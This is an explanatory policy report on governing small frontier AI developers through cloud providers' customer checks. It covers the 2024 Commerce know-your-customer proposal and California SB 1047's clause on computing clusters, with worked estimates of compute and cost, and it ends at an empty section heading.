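# Regulating small AI developers through cloud providers and access to computing power

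## How small AI developers obtain computing power, and where rules can reach them

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The biggest AI companies own data centers full of these chips. Most newer developers own few and rent the rest from a cloud company, by the hour or under contracts that run for years. The rented chips stay in the cloud company's data center, and the developer's engineers use them over the internet.

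This gives governments an indirect way to regulate AI developers. A government can require whoever supplies the chips to check customers, keep records, report large projects or refuse service, which affects even developers that no statute names. Banks already make similar checks on who owns an account. Since 2024, US officials and legislators have proposed or issued several such rules, some for chip sellers, some for data centers and some for cloud companies. A few suppliers are easier to supervise than an unknown number of developers, but a small company could lose access to chips because of a check it never saw and have nobody to appeal to.

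"Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. People measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chips multiplied by time. A compute provider is any company that rents it out. A small frontier developer is a company or group that tries to build models near the state of the art without the revenue or data centers of the largest firms. Such developers are small only compared with those firms, and some sign contracts worth billions of dollars.

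### From the chip designer to the developer

Nvidia designs most AI chips and pays a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. A server maker mounts the chips in machines and racks. A data-center operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. A cloud company then rents out the machines, usually as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on rented processors, storage and networks. Sometimes the developer rents through a reseller rather than directly from the cloud company.

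One company can fill several of these places. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centers, rents out both its own chips and Nvidia's, and builds the Gemini models. In other markets, a different company fills each place. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes such a market in the Malaysian state of Johor, where operators such as DayOne and Bridge Data Centres run sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. An intermediary called Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and at one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge. In a deal like that, the owner of the building may know only the intermediary, and the chip designer may know only the first buyer, so a rule's effect depends heavily on which company it applies to.

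Sellers of computing power also vary. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists hyperscale clouds (very large general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's), "neoclouds" that specialize in AI chips, marketplaces, and routers or aggregators that collect offers from other sellers.

Reflection AI is an example of a small frontier developer that rents its computing power. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it, and it builds open models as an alternative to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). A month later it signed for more than $1 billion of capacity from Nebius, according to CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius*. Nebius is an Amsterdam neocloud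 that came out of the breakup of Yandex and also serves Microsoft and Meta. Inc. Russia adds that both contracts involve GB300 chips from Nvidia, which is also an investor in Reflection, and that Reflection had opened talks to raise $2.5 billion. The SpaceX contract alone is worth about two and a half times that amount.

Thinking Machines Lab, whose chief executive is Mira Murati, has arranged to get computing power through both Google Cloud and Nvidia. In April, Google Cloud (2026) announced that the company would rent GB300 machines for frontier training, extending a relationship from 2025. A single source put the agreement's value in the single-digit billions of dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Expands Partnership With Nvidia To Announce Advanced Cloud Supercomputers*. The month before, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) had announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one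 gigawatt of its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, starting early in 2027, and Nvidia also invested in the company. Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory run by David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, has chosen Google Cloud for its Vera Rubin chips, as Adshead reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026).

A duty on three providers (SpaceX, Nebius and Google Cloud) would affect all three developers. These are easy cases, though, because the companies announce their contracts. Developers that rent smaller amounts of computing power through a marketplace make no such announcements, and regulators know least about this kind of customer.

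Chips were also scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a surge in demand at both hyperscalers and neoclouds, with newly funded laboratories among the buyers. In a shortage, a provider loses little by turning away a customer who is hard to check, and that customer will probably struggle to find chips elsewhere.

### Why regulators look at compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why compute is a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or skilled people. It identifies four properties that make compute useful for this purpose.

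Outsiders can detect the computing power used for large-scale training, because it takes thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Computing power can also be counted, in chips or in operations per second. Its supply chain is narrow. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-center AI chips at over 90% and reported that one foundry, TSMC, had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the more advanced chips in 2020.

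Their figures are old, and chip design has become a little less concentrated since. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPU chips, and Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A year earlier, Parekh had called Google a distant second to Nvidia. The rental step is harder to assess. Sastry and colleagues described cloud computing as the business of a few large providers. That is true of the biggest clusters, but neoclouds and marketplaces give a small developer many more possible suppliers than a chip designer has among foundries.

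Sastry and colleagues argued for regulating computing power instead of the finished model. A trained model runs on relatively little hardware, and people can share or steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A rule on use therefore comes too late for the worst risks, whereas training is the stage at which a project is large enough to notice.

But finding a large data center does not reveal what runs inside it. Most such buildings host AI work alongside ordinary computing, and only the operator can tell the two apart. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this and noted the privacy problem that comes with it. This reliance on the operator is also why attention moved from the chips to the companies that rent them out.

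### The compute provider as a regulatory intermediary

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops that idea most fully. It argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries between the government and AI developers, as airlines do in verifying passengers' identities and banks do in checking for money laundering. It proposes four roles for the providers.

- **Securing systems.** The provider guards its buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model. Heim and colleagues thought current practice good enough against opportunistic thieves and almost certainly too weak against state-backed hackers.
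- **Keeping records.** The provider retains information on who used how much compute, and hands it over when the law requires. Providers already collect most of this for billing.
- **Verifying.** The provider actively checks who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much compute the work consumes, and compares the results with what the customer has declared.
- **Enforcing.** The provider limits or ends service to a customer that breaks the rules. Milder steps include stopping one job, reducing the number of chips or imposing a fine.

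Of these roles, record keeping may place no burden on a small developer, while enforcement can stop its training run halfway. Heim and colleagues also allow that a provider might act on information it has not checked itself, such as intelligence from a law-enforcement agency. The customer could then find it hard to learn what it is accused of. They mention in passing that a process for appeal and corrective action could accompany such powers, and they describe the scheme as a conceptual model that is not ready to implement.

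They expected little harm to competition because the scheme would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That threshold protects students, hobbyists and ordinary start-ups, but not Reflection or Thinking Machines, which are small next to Google and still spend on that scale. Anyone claiming that compute rules spare small developers should therefore specify which kind.

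Cloud providers' own interests also complicate their role as regulatory intermediaries. Heim and colleagues worried that a provider and developer in a close partnership would both profit from fast progress and so have a reason to collude in false reporting. Competition between provider and developer matters as much for small developers. Google Cloud rents chips to laboratories whose models may compete with Gemini, so letting providers inspect or refuse these customers would give Google power over potential rivals. Heim and colleagues pointed to industries that restrict how a platform's owner may trade on it, and suggested a similar approach for cloud computing.

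### What a provider can and cannot see

How much of this would work depends on what a provider can observe. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
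| Customer details | Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
| Billing data | Type of chip, number, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Machine data | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | The provider does not see it |

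A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's work from billing data. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them is probably going to train a large model, and the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented limits how large it can be. Heim and colleagues call this calculation compute accounting. A provider can refine it with readings from the chips, but even the rough calculation shows which customers could have crossed a training threshold.

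Telling one kind of work from another is less certain. Researchers trained a classifier on records of over 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at MIT, and it distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that such a classifier might be less accurate in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and no customer was trying to fool them. An error rate of 5% is also high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

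A determined customer can split a training run across several providers or accounts so that no single bill looks large. Unless providers share information, each sees only its own part of the run. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers share information while protecting privacy, and that they monitor the rate of use as well as the total.

The amount of computing a customer uses doesn't reveal its purpose, because a dangerous model and a harmless one of equal size can require the same number of operations. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, notes that providers use encryption and contractual promises to keep customers' data confidential, but that governments could require them to open that data and disclose more than usage and transaction records. This would improve the check but remove much of the confidentiality that customers pay for. Heim and colleagues hope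 that "confidential computing", a set of hardware features already present in Nvidia's H100 chip, could let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial operation.

Cloud providers also cannot see some developers. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the UN's telecommunications agency, people can often train and run less demanding models on widely available hardware, where cloud companies have little ability to oversee them.

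### Converting chips into operations and dollars

Export rules measure the power of chips, training rules count operations, and developers think in dollars. A worked example connects the three.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works on. The H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, the figure ChinaTalk also uses. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them reach the same total.

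No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^18 per hour. A common training threshold is 10^26 operations, the number in President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. Reaching it would take roughly 70 million H100-hours. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about 92,000 hours, or ten and a half years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s.

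These numbers are rough, and the 70 million H100-hours is probably accurate to within a factor of two. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million H100-hours, which is nearly double. Their assumption of 34% utilization explains only part of the gap. Their numbers also imply a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second, well below 990 trillion, a difference they do not explain. In the other direction, a developer that trains entirely on 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would need half the hours.

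IntuitionLabs collected list prices for computing power on October 10, 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the rate Nebius has charged since October 1.

| Seller | Price per H100-hour | 760 H100s for a year | 10^26 operations (70 million H100-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lambda, Runpod | $3.99 | $27 million | $280 million |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $30 million | $315 million |
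| Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.97 | $40 million | $418 million |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $46 million | $482 million |

These are list prices for rented chips, which a large customer would negotiate, and they leave out staff, data and failed experiments. They also change quickly: H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to data from the firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At Lambda's 2025 price of $2.99, the same 10^26 operations would have cost about $210 million. The size of company that can afford to cross a fixed threshold in operations therefore changes with rental prices.

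The two thresholds apply to very different developers. At Nebius's rate, 760 H100s cost about $2.5 million a month, which a well-funded start-up can pay. A run of 10^26 operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few small developers can afford. Reflection is an exception, since its reported payments to SpaceX would cover the $315 million in a little over two months.

### Four questions for any such rule

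Rules on chip sellers, data centers and cloud companies differ so much in form that comparing them needs a fixed set of questions.

- **Who carries the duty?** It may fall on the chip seller, the data-center operator, the cloud company, the reseller or the developer itself. Each sees a different part of the chain, and each has its own reasons to be strict or lax.
- **Which small developers does it touch?** The text of a rule may name only very large projects or foreign customers. Its practical reach also includes developers that a provider checks, delays or refuses in order to be safe.
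- **What can a developer know and contest?** A developer can plan around a published threshold. It has much less protection if a provider can refuse it without giving reasons, or if no person or court can review the refusal.
- **What effect has anyone shown?** Evidence would be a training run that a check uncovered or prevented, or a measurable change in who gets chips. A forecast, or a demonstration that a check is technically feasible, is weaker support.

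## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed to make American cloud companies find out which customers were foreign, verify who those customers were, and report any that trained certain large AI models. No final rule is known to have followed. The proposal still shows in detail what a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on compute providers would involve, including steps a small developer would never see.

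### Two executive orders and a research proposal

Officials first wanted these identity checks to catch hackers. The legal basis dates to April 1, 2015, when the president declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Commerce's later proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), justifies the checks on the grounds that attackers who rent American servers are hard to trace because they can quickly move to new ones, and that foreign resellers may keep no record of who they are.

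Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21. More than two years passed before it published a draft rule.

In the meantime the idea acquired a second purpose. In October 2023, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed KYC checks as a way to oversee the most capable AI models. Their scheme had four parts:

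- a threshold, in compute, that moves over time to capture high-risk frontier development and spare everyone else;
- clear requirements for providers to keep records and report high-risk customers;
- enough government capacity to design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it;
- work with other countries so that they adopt similar rules.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services, and to require a report whenever a foreigner used those services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

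Egan and Heim's paper came before Commerce's proposal, but there is no sign that it shaped the rule. Commerce's text does not cite the paper, and the identity check was already in the 2021 order. An important difference for small developers is that Egan and Heim wanted a compute threshold to keep the burden off developers outside frontier AI, while Commerce proposed identity checks for every foreign customer, however little it rented. Commerce left open a threshold only for the training report.

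### Identifying the customer and its owners

The duty would have fallen on every American person or company that offers infrastructure as a service, including resellers. Commerce defined the service broadly enough to take in free trials, content delivery networks and proxy servers. Each provider would have had to write and run a customer identification program, which works roughly like this:

1. The provider asks each new customer enough to decide whether the customer and all its owners are US persons. If they are, the rule does not apply to the account.
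2. From a foreign customer it takes a name, an address, the place from which the customer will use the service, payment details, an email address and a phone number. It also records the internet addresses from which the customer connects, with the date and time of each access.
3. It checks the customer's identity, from documents or by other means, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.
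4. If it cannot form that belief, it follows its own written procedures on when to refuse the account, restrict it, monitor it or close it.
5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it.
6. Every year it certifies the program to Commerce, stating how many customers it has, who its foreign resellers are, and how many foreign accounts it has failed to verify.

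Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and unduly burdensome. The proposal would have let each provider choose methods that suited its size and risks. This would have saved providers money, but two providers could have asked the same developer for different evidence and reached different conclusions.

The draft is inconsistent about American customers. In the explanatory text, Commerce wanted providers to collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, but the rule itself lists that data only for foreign ones. Either way, an American start-up would have had to convince the provider that it was American.

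A company's beneficial owners would have gone through the same checks. Commerce proposed to define a beneficial owner as any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it, and asked the public what substantial control should mean. One foreign beneficial owner would have made the whole account subject to the rule, even if the company was incorporated in Delaware.

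The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, though, not just citizens. An Indian founder who lives in San Francisco and owns 30% of a start-up would not count as foreign. She would if she moved back to Bangalore, unless she had US citizenship or permanent residence. The 25% ownership threshold is also easy to avoid. If five investors hold 20% each, none of them meets it, and the provider can rely only on the undefined test of control.

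### Foreign resellers

Commerce planned to regulate foreign resellers through the American companies that supply them. A provider would have been allowed to do business only with foreign resellers that had their own written identification programs, held to the same standard. If Commerce asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have had ten days to hand it over. The provider would also have filed the yearly certification for each reseller along with its own.

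The provider would also have had to take steps to close a reseller's account on evidence that the reseller was not running its program or was making no good-faith effort to stop misuse. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The draft does not mention the reseller's other customers, so a developer could lose access to its chips in the middle of a training run because its reseller had mishandled another customer's paperwork.

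American resellers of cloud services would also have counted as providers. If the cloud company whose services they resold agreed, they could have adopted its customer identification program instead of writing their own.

### The report on large training runs

The training report applied to large AI models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Under Commerce's definition, a model had to meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern", and its capabilities had to be ones that could help with tasks such as finding software flaws, tricking people or running disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (numbers set during training) that poses, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security.

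A developer cannot tell from this whether its own model qualifies. Commerce planned to settle that later by publishing technical conditions, which it could revise as the technology changed. It said the conditions might include an amount of compute but did not propose a number.

A provider would have had to report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in training such a model, within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. A provider would have counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability of such training, and Commerce could have inferred that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Providers would also have had to describe to Commerce the tools they used to detect these training runs. In practice, they would have had to rely on billing data and what customers told them.

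Commerce gave several examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, paying partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a qualifying model. In another, a project becomes reportable after it has begun, because changes in the training procedure or new findings about the model suggest that the model will meet the conditions.

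The contents of the report went well beyond the customer's name:

- the identity, owners, payment details and internet addresses already on file;
- the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the model of chip;
- the developer's policies for protecting the model's weights;
- any breach in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

A cloud provider does not hold the last two items, so the developer would have had to supply them. After reading a report, Commerce could have asked for more information on anything that concerned national security, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

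### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

The proposal also gave the Secretary of Commerce power to restrict foreigners' access through two "special measures". One let the Secretary prohibit or put conditions on accounts for a named foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of offering services that others used that way. The other applied to everyone in a country where a significant number of people did either of these things, so a developer there could lose access without having done anything wrong.

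Before imposing a measure, the Secretary of Commerce would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. The Secretary would publish the reasons in an unclassified document. A measure would last up to a year unless Commerce extended it. The draft is inconsistent about when a measure would start. Under the explanatory text, it would start 30 days after publication, while under the rule itself it would start immediately, with at least 180 days for providers to comply. Neither part includes a procedure for the foreigner concerned to respond to the evidence.

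A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program. To qualify, it needed a program to deter abuse, approved by its board or senior management, under which it monitored accounts for "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity. Cooperating with police investigations and belonging to an industry data-sharing group counted in its favor. Exempt providers still had to file training reports, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

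Customers would not necessarily be better off with an exempt provider. It would check fewer identity documents, but it would watch behavior more closely and could suspend an account over a red flag. An identification program had to describe some means of redress for customers whose identity the provider could not verify. The requirements for the deterrence program include no similar provision for redress.

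The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A person who broke the rule willfully risked a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Someone facing a civil penalty had 30 days to object in writing, and the Secretary then had 30 days to decide.

The draft would have penalized a provider for serving a customer without the proper checks or reports, but not for turning away a legitimate customer. A cautious provider would therefore have had reason to refuse customers whose owners were hard to identify, a practice known in banking as de-risking.

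### What Commerce expected it to cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower count covers a core group of cloud providers in the United States. The higher count adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce said most of them probably do not resell cloud services. The ranges are wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many cloud resellers there were.

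The per-firm estimates are more useful. The table adds up the staff time Commerce assumed for a provider with at least one foreign reseller.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once: reading the rule, writing the program, training foreign resellers | $26,976 | $26,976 |
| Yearly: checking new accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Yearly: updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 |
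| Yearly: certifying to Commerce | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Yearly: handling reports from resellers and on training runs | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Yearly total | $14,579 | $93,181 |

Commerce's estimate of the cost of checking accounts assumes that each check takes 20 minutes and costs $39, and that a provider opens 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need one. Both the time and the number of accounts look low. Twenty minutes may be enough to check one person with a passport, but probably not a company with owners in several countries. Commerce also said that four large providers dominate the market, and each of them almost certainly signs up more than 1,000 foreign customers a year. At 100,000 accounts, the checks alone would cost $3.9 million, which a company of that size can easily afford.

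In the low estimate, nearly three-quarters of the yearly compliance cost stays the same however many customers a firm has. The sums are modest, but they are a bigger burden for a small GPU cloud or reseller than for Amazon. Commerce considered exempting small firms but rejected the idea because attackers could then gain access through the exempt firms.

Commerce did not estimate what the program would cost foreign resellers. Its $409,200 estimate of the government's own expenses looks wrong, because 500 notifications, each requiring ten hours from each of two officials at $102.30 an hour, would cost $1.02 million. Commerce also admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. The proposal therefore contains no evidence that identity checks would prevent any attacks.

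### A Canadian lab that rents 2,000 H100s

Suppose a fifteen-person lab in Montreal rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days from a Canadian reseller, which gets them from an American cloud company. Two founders own 30% each, a Toronto investment fund owns 25%, and employees own the rest. At Nebius's rate of $4.50 per GPU per hour, the rental costs about $19 million.

The lab and both founders are foreign, so the reseller must identify all three. It must also find out whether one individual controls the fund's 25%, and whether anyone else, such as a chief executive with few shares, has substantial control. The table shows where the information goes next.

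| Stage | What the lab discloses | Who receives it | What the lab must be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the account | Names, addresses, owners, payment details, place of use | The reseller | Nothing specific, though the reseller needs some means of redress if verification fails |
| Using the chips | Internet address, date and time of access | The reseller | Nothing |
| Yearly certification | Nothing new | The cloud company, then Commerce, mostly as totals | Nothing |
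| Training report, if the model qualifies | Size and dates of the run, chips, security of the weights, past breaches | The reseller, the cloud company within 15 days, Commerce within 30 | Nothing |

Commerce had not written the conditions that would determine whether the model qualifies. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is 6% of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order. The lab would need about four years to reach 10^26 at that rate, so nobody would have reported the run if Commerce had adopted that threshold.

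But 6 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A model of that size is well within the "tens of billions of parameters" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. If the lab was training the model to find software flaws, a careful reseller might have reported it under the broader definition.

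The lab might not have known about the report. Commerce defined an identification program as one that sets out how a provider will notify customers when it discloses their identifying information. But there is no mention of this notice in the section that lists the program's requirements or in the section on training reports. The lab could guess that a report was under way if someone asked about its past security breaches.

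If the reseller could not verify one founder, it could refuse the lab or restrict its account. The draft required the reseller to offer some redress but let it choose the form. The draft set no deadline, did not require the reseller to give reasons, and provided no appeal to Commerce. The reseller would also have little reason to accept the risk of serving the lab. If a mistake led to a penalty based on the full rental, the maximum for the American company would be about $39 million.

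If the lab had rented from an American reseller, the checks would have been similar, but the reseller would have reported directly to Commerce within 15 days. If it had rented from a Canadian cloud company that owned its chips and kept them in Canada, the rule would not have applied. Commerce also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from its definition of a provider, after several commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's service could presumably still count as a foreign reseller.

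### Objections and replies

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. In a note from that day, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump described the proposed duties as significant. Two of the organizations that commented objected mainly that the duties would not work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, called KYC requirements costly, especially burdensome for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself and to promote good security practice among providers instead. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed that foreign attackers should not be able to exploit American clouds but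 thought the proposal had several flaws that would make it ineffective.

Some of the 21 commenters in 2021, whom Commerce did not name, had also argued that skilled attackers know how to get past an identity check. The objection is strong against the rule's original purpose, since a hacker needs only a few servers for a short time and can rent them with a stolen identity. It is weaker for large training runs, because the provider could see from the bill for thousands of chips which customers to examine closely, even if they had given false names.

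Many supporters in 2021 favored record keeping across a wide range of services so that the rule would capture more malicious activity, much the same concern that led critics to doubt the checks. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and some opposed any exemptions. However, these comments addressed the 2021 order and predate the plan to report AI training.

Most commenters in 2021 expected the cost burden to be substantial, and several asked for flexibility to adapt the checks to the risk. Commerce largely agreed. Its proposal let providers design their own programs and let small resellers use another company's. This partly addresses the Chamber's complaint about small businesses, though resellers using another company's program must still check their customers and file certifications.

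Commenters raised privacy concerns because European and Californian laws restrict what companies may do with personal data. Commerce replied that those laws either did not protect this information or made exceptions for this kind of collection. Its proposal also required providers to limit which employees could see the records. Commerce did not address commercial confidentiality. The US government would learn from a training report when a foreign company was training a model, how large the run was and which chips it used, which is information that would also interest the company's competitors.

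Commenters also warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to clouds in other countries. Commerce answered that the Secretary would consider the competitive harm before using them. That answer did not address the ordinary checks, which any foreign customer could avoid by renting abroad. Egan and Heim had recognized that other countries would need to adopt similar rules, which Commerce could not bring about with a domestic regulation.

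Commerce more or less acknowledged that the vague trigger for training reports was a weakness. It asked for comments on the definition, on how to update the technical conditions, and on which red flags should create a presumption that a foreigner was training a model that required a report. A published numerical threshold would have settled most of these questions for developers, but anyone who wanted to avoid a report would also have known what to stay below.

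### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, was still in force as of March 24, 2026. A presidential notice of that date, published on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, extends the cyber emergency beyond April 1, 2026, and lists the orders that support it. It marks 14110 as revoked but not 13984.

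The revocation of Biden's order removed the stated basis for two parts of the proposal, the training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers run identification programs. The identity checks by American providers and the special measures come from the 2021 order, which Trump himself had signed, so Commerce could in principle still finish those parts.

The 2021 order told Commerce to propose regulations, which it did in 2024, but nothing obliges it to finalize them quickly. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the public AI policy database AGORA, still listed the text as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 18, 2025. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal or let it lapse. The difference matters little to cloud companies, because a proposed rule isn't binding. The US rule of November 2026 puts a duty of diligence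 on chip suppliers rather than cloud providers.

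## Duties on domestic computing clusters: California's SB 1047 and later US bills

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have placed no further requirements on an American lab once it had proved its nationality. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed later that year, made no distinction by nationality. Most of the bill concerned developers of very large models, but one clause applied to companies that rent out computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Later state laws and federal safety bills put their duties on developers, and none is known to have revived the clause.

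### The cluster clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, linked by data-center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak speed for 16-bit operations, or about half as many for 8-bit operations. The bill did not specify which type of operation to count.

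The clause applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this generally meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator of the cluster needed written procedures to:

1. identify the customer, record its business purpose, contact details and means of payment (down to the card, account or cryptocurrency wallet), and do so while it was still a prospective customer;
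2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
4. keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access;
5. keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request;
6. be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

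A California Assembly committee analysis described these as "know your customer" requirements. They were lighter than Commerce's version in that the operator did not have to trace the customer's owners. The operator could also ask a company for corporate contact details instead of an employee's name.

Under the bill, an operator that concluded a customer intended to train a covered model had to keep a record of that conclusion. It did not have to refuse the customer, and it had to disclose the conclusion only if the Attorney General asked.

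The shutdown requirement applied to every model the customer trained or ran on the cluster, whether or not it was a covered model. Developers of covered models had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, but cluster operators did not. The clause also gave operators' customers no right to notice, an explanation or an appeal.

The bill set a civil penalty for operators that broke these rules of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. A court could also award damages. The $50,000 and $100,000 penalties are tiny next to a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so they gave operators less reason to turn customers away than Commerce's proposal, which allowed penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction.

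### Which small developers the clause would have reached

The developer duties depended on what a company trained. The operator's duties were triggered by how much computing power a customer used, so a developer could go through the customer checks without ever training a covered model.

Suppose a lab rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days inside a very large cluster. At Nebius's rate it pays about $311 million, and at 40% utilization it performs roughly 10^26 operations. It uses 40% of them on one model, 30% on another and the rest on experiments. Neither model comes near the threshold, so the lab needs no safety protocol, outside audit or yearly statement to the Attorney General. But because the lab has used enough computing power in total to train a covered model, the operator must identify it, ask about its plans, log its access and be ready to shut down the computing resources it uses.

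The same goes for a company that rents this many chips to serve an existing model to users. An intermediary that rents them for resale is also a customer, and the clause did not require the operator to check the developer that rents from the intermediary.

A cautious operator might have started checking at a much lower level of computing use, because the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) another covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. That much fine-tuning takes about 21 million H100-hours, or 9,700 H100s for 90 days, and costs about $95 million at Nebius's rate. An operator that could not see what a customer was training could not rule out such fine-tuning.

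The clause also set no period over which to add up a customer's use, so even 760 H100s would be "sufficient" for 10^26 operations if they ran for ten and a half years. On an ordinary reading, though, the clause would not have covered the 15-person Montreal lab with 2,000 H100s, because its 90-day run reached only a fifth of the fine-tuning threshold. It would have covered only those small developers on the scale of Reflection or Thinking Machines.

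Depending on the clouds they chose, two labs could also have trained identical models with only one facing questions from its provider. At 40% utilization, the smallest cluster the bill covered would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a third of that size could do the same work in under 90 days, and on the 16-bit count its operator would have had no duties.

### Commerce's proposal for quarterly reports

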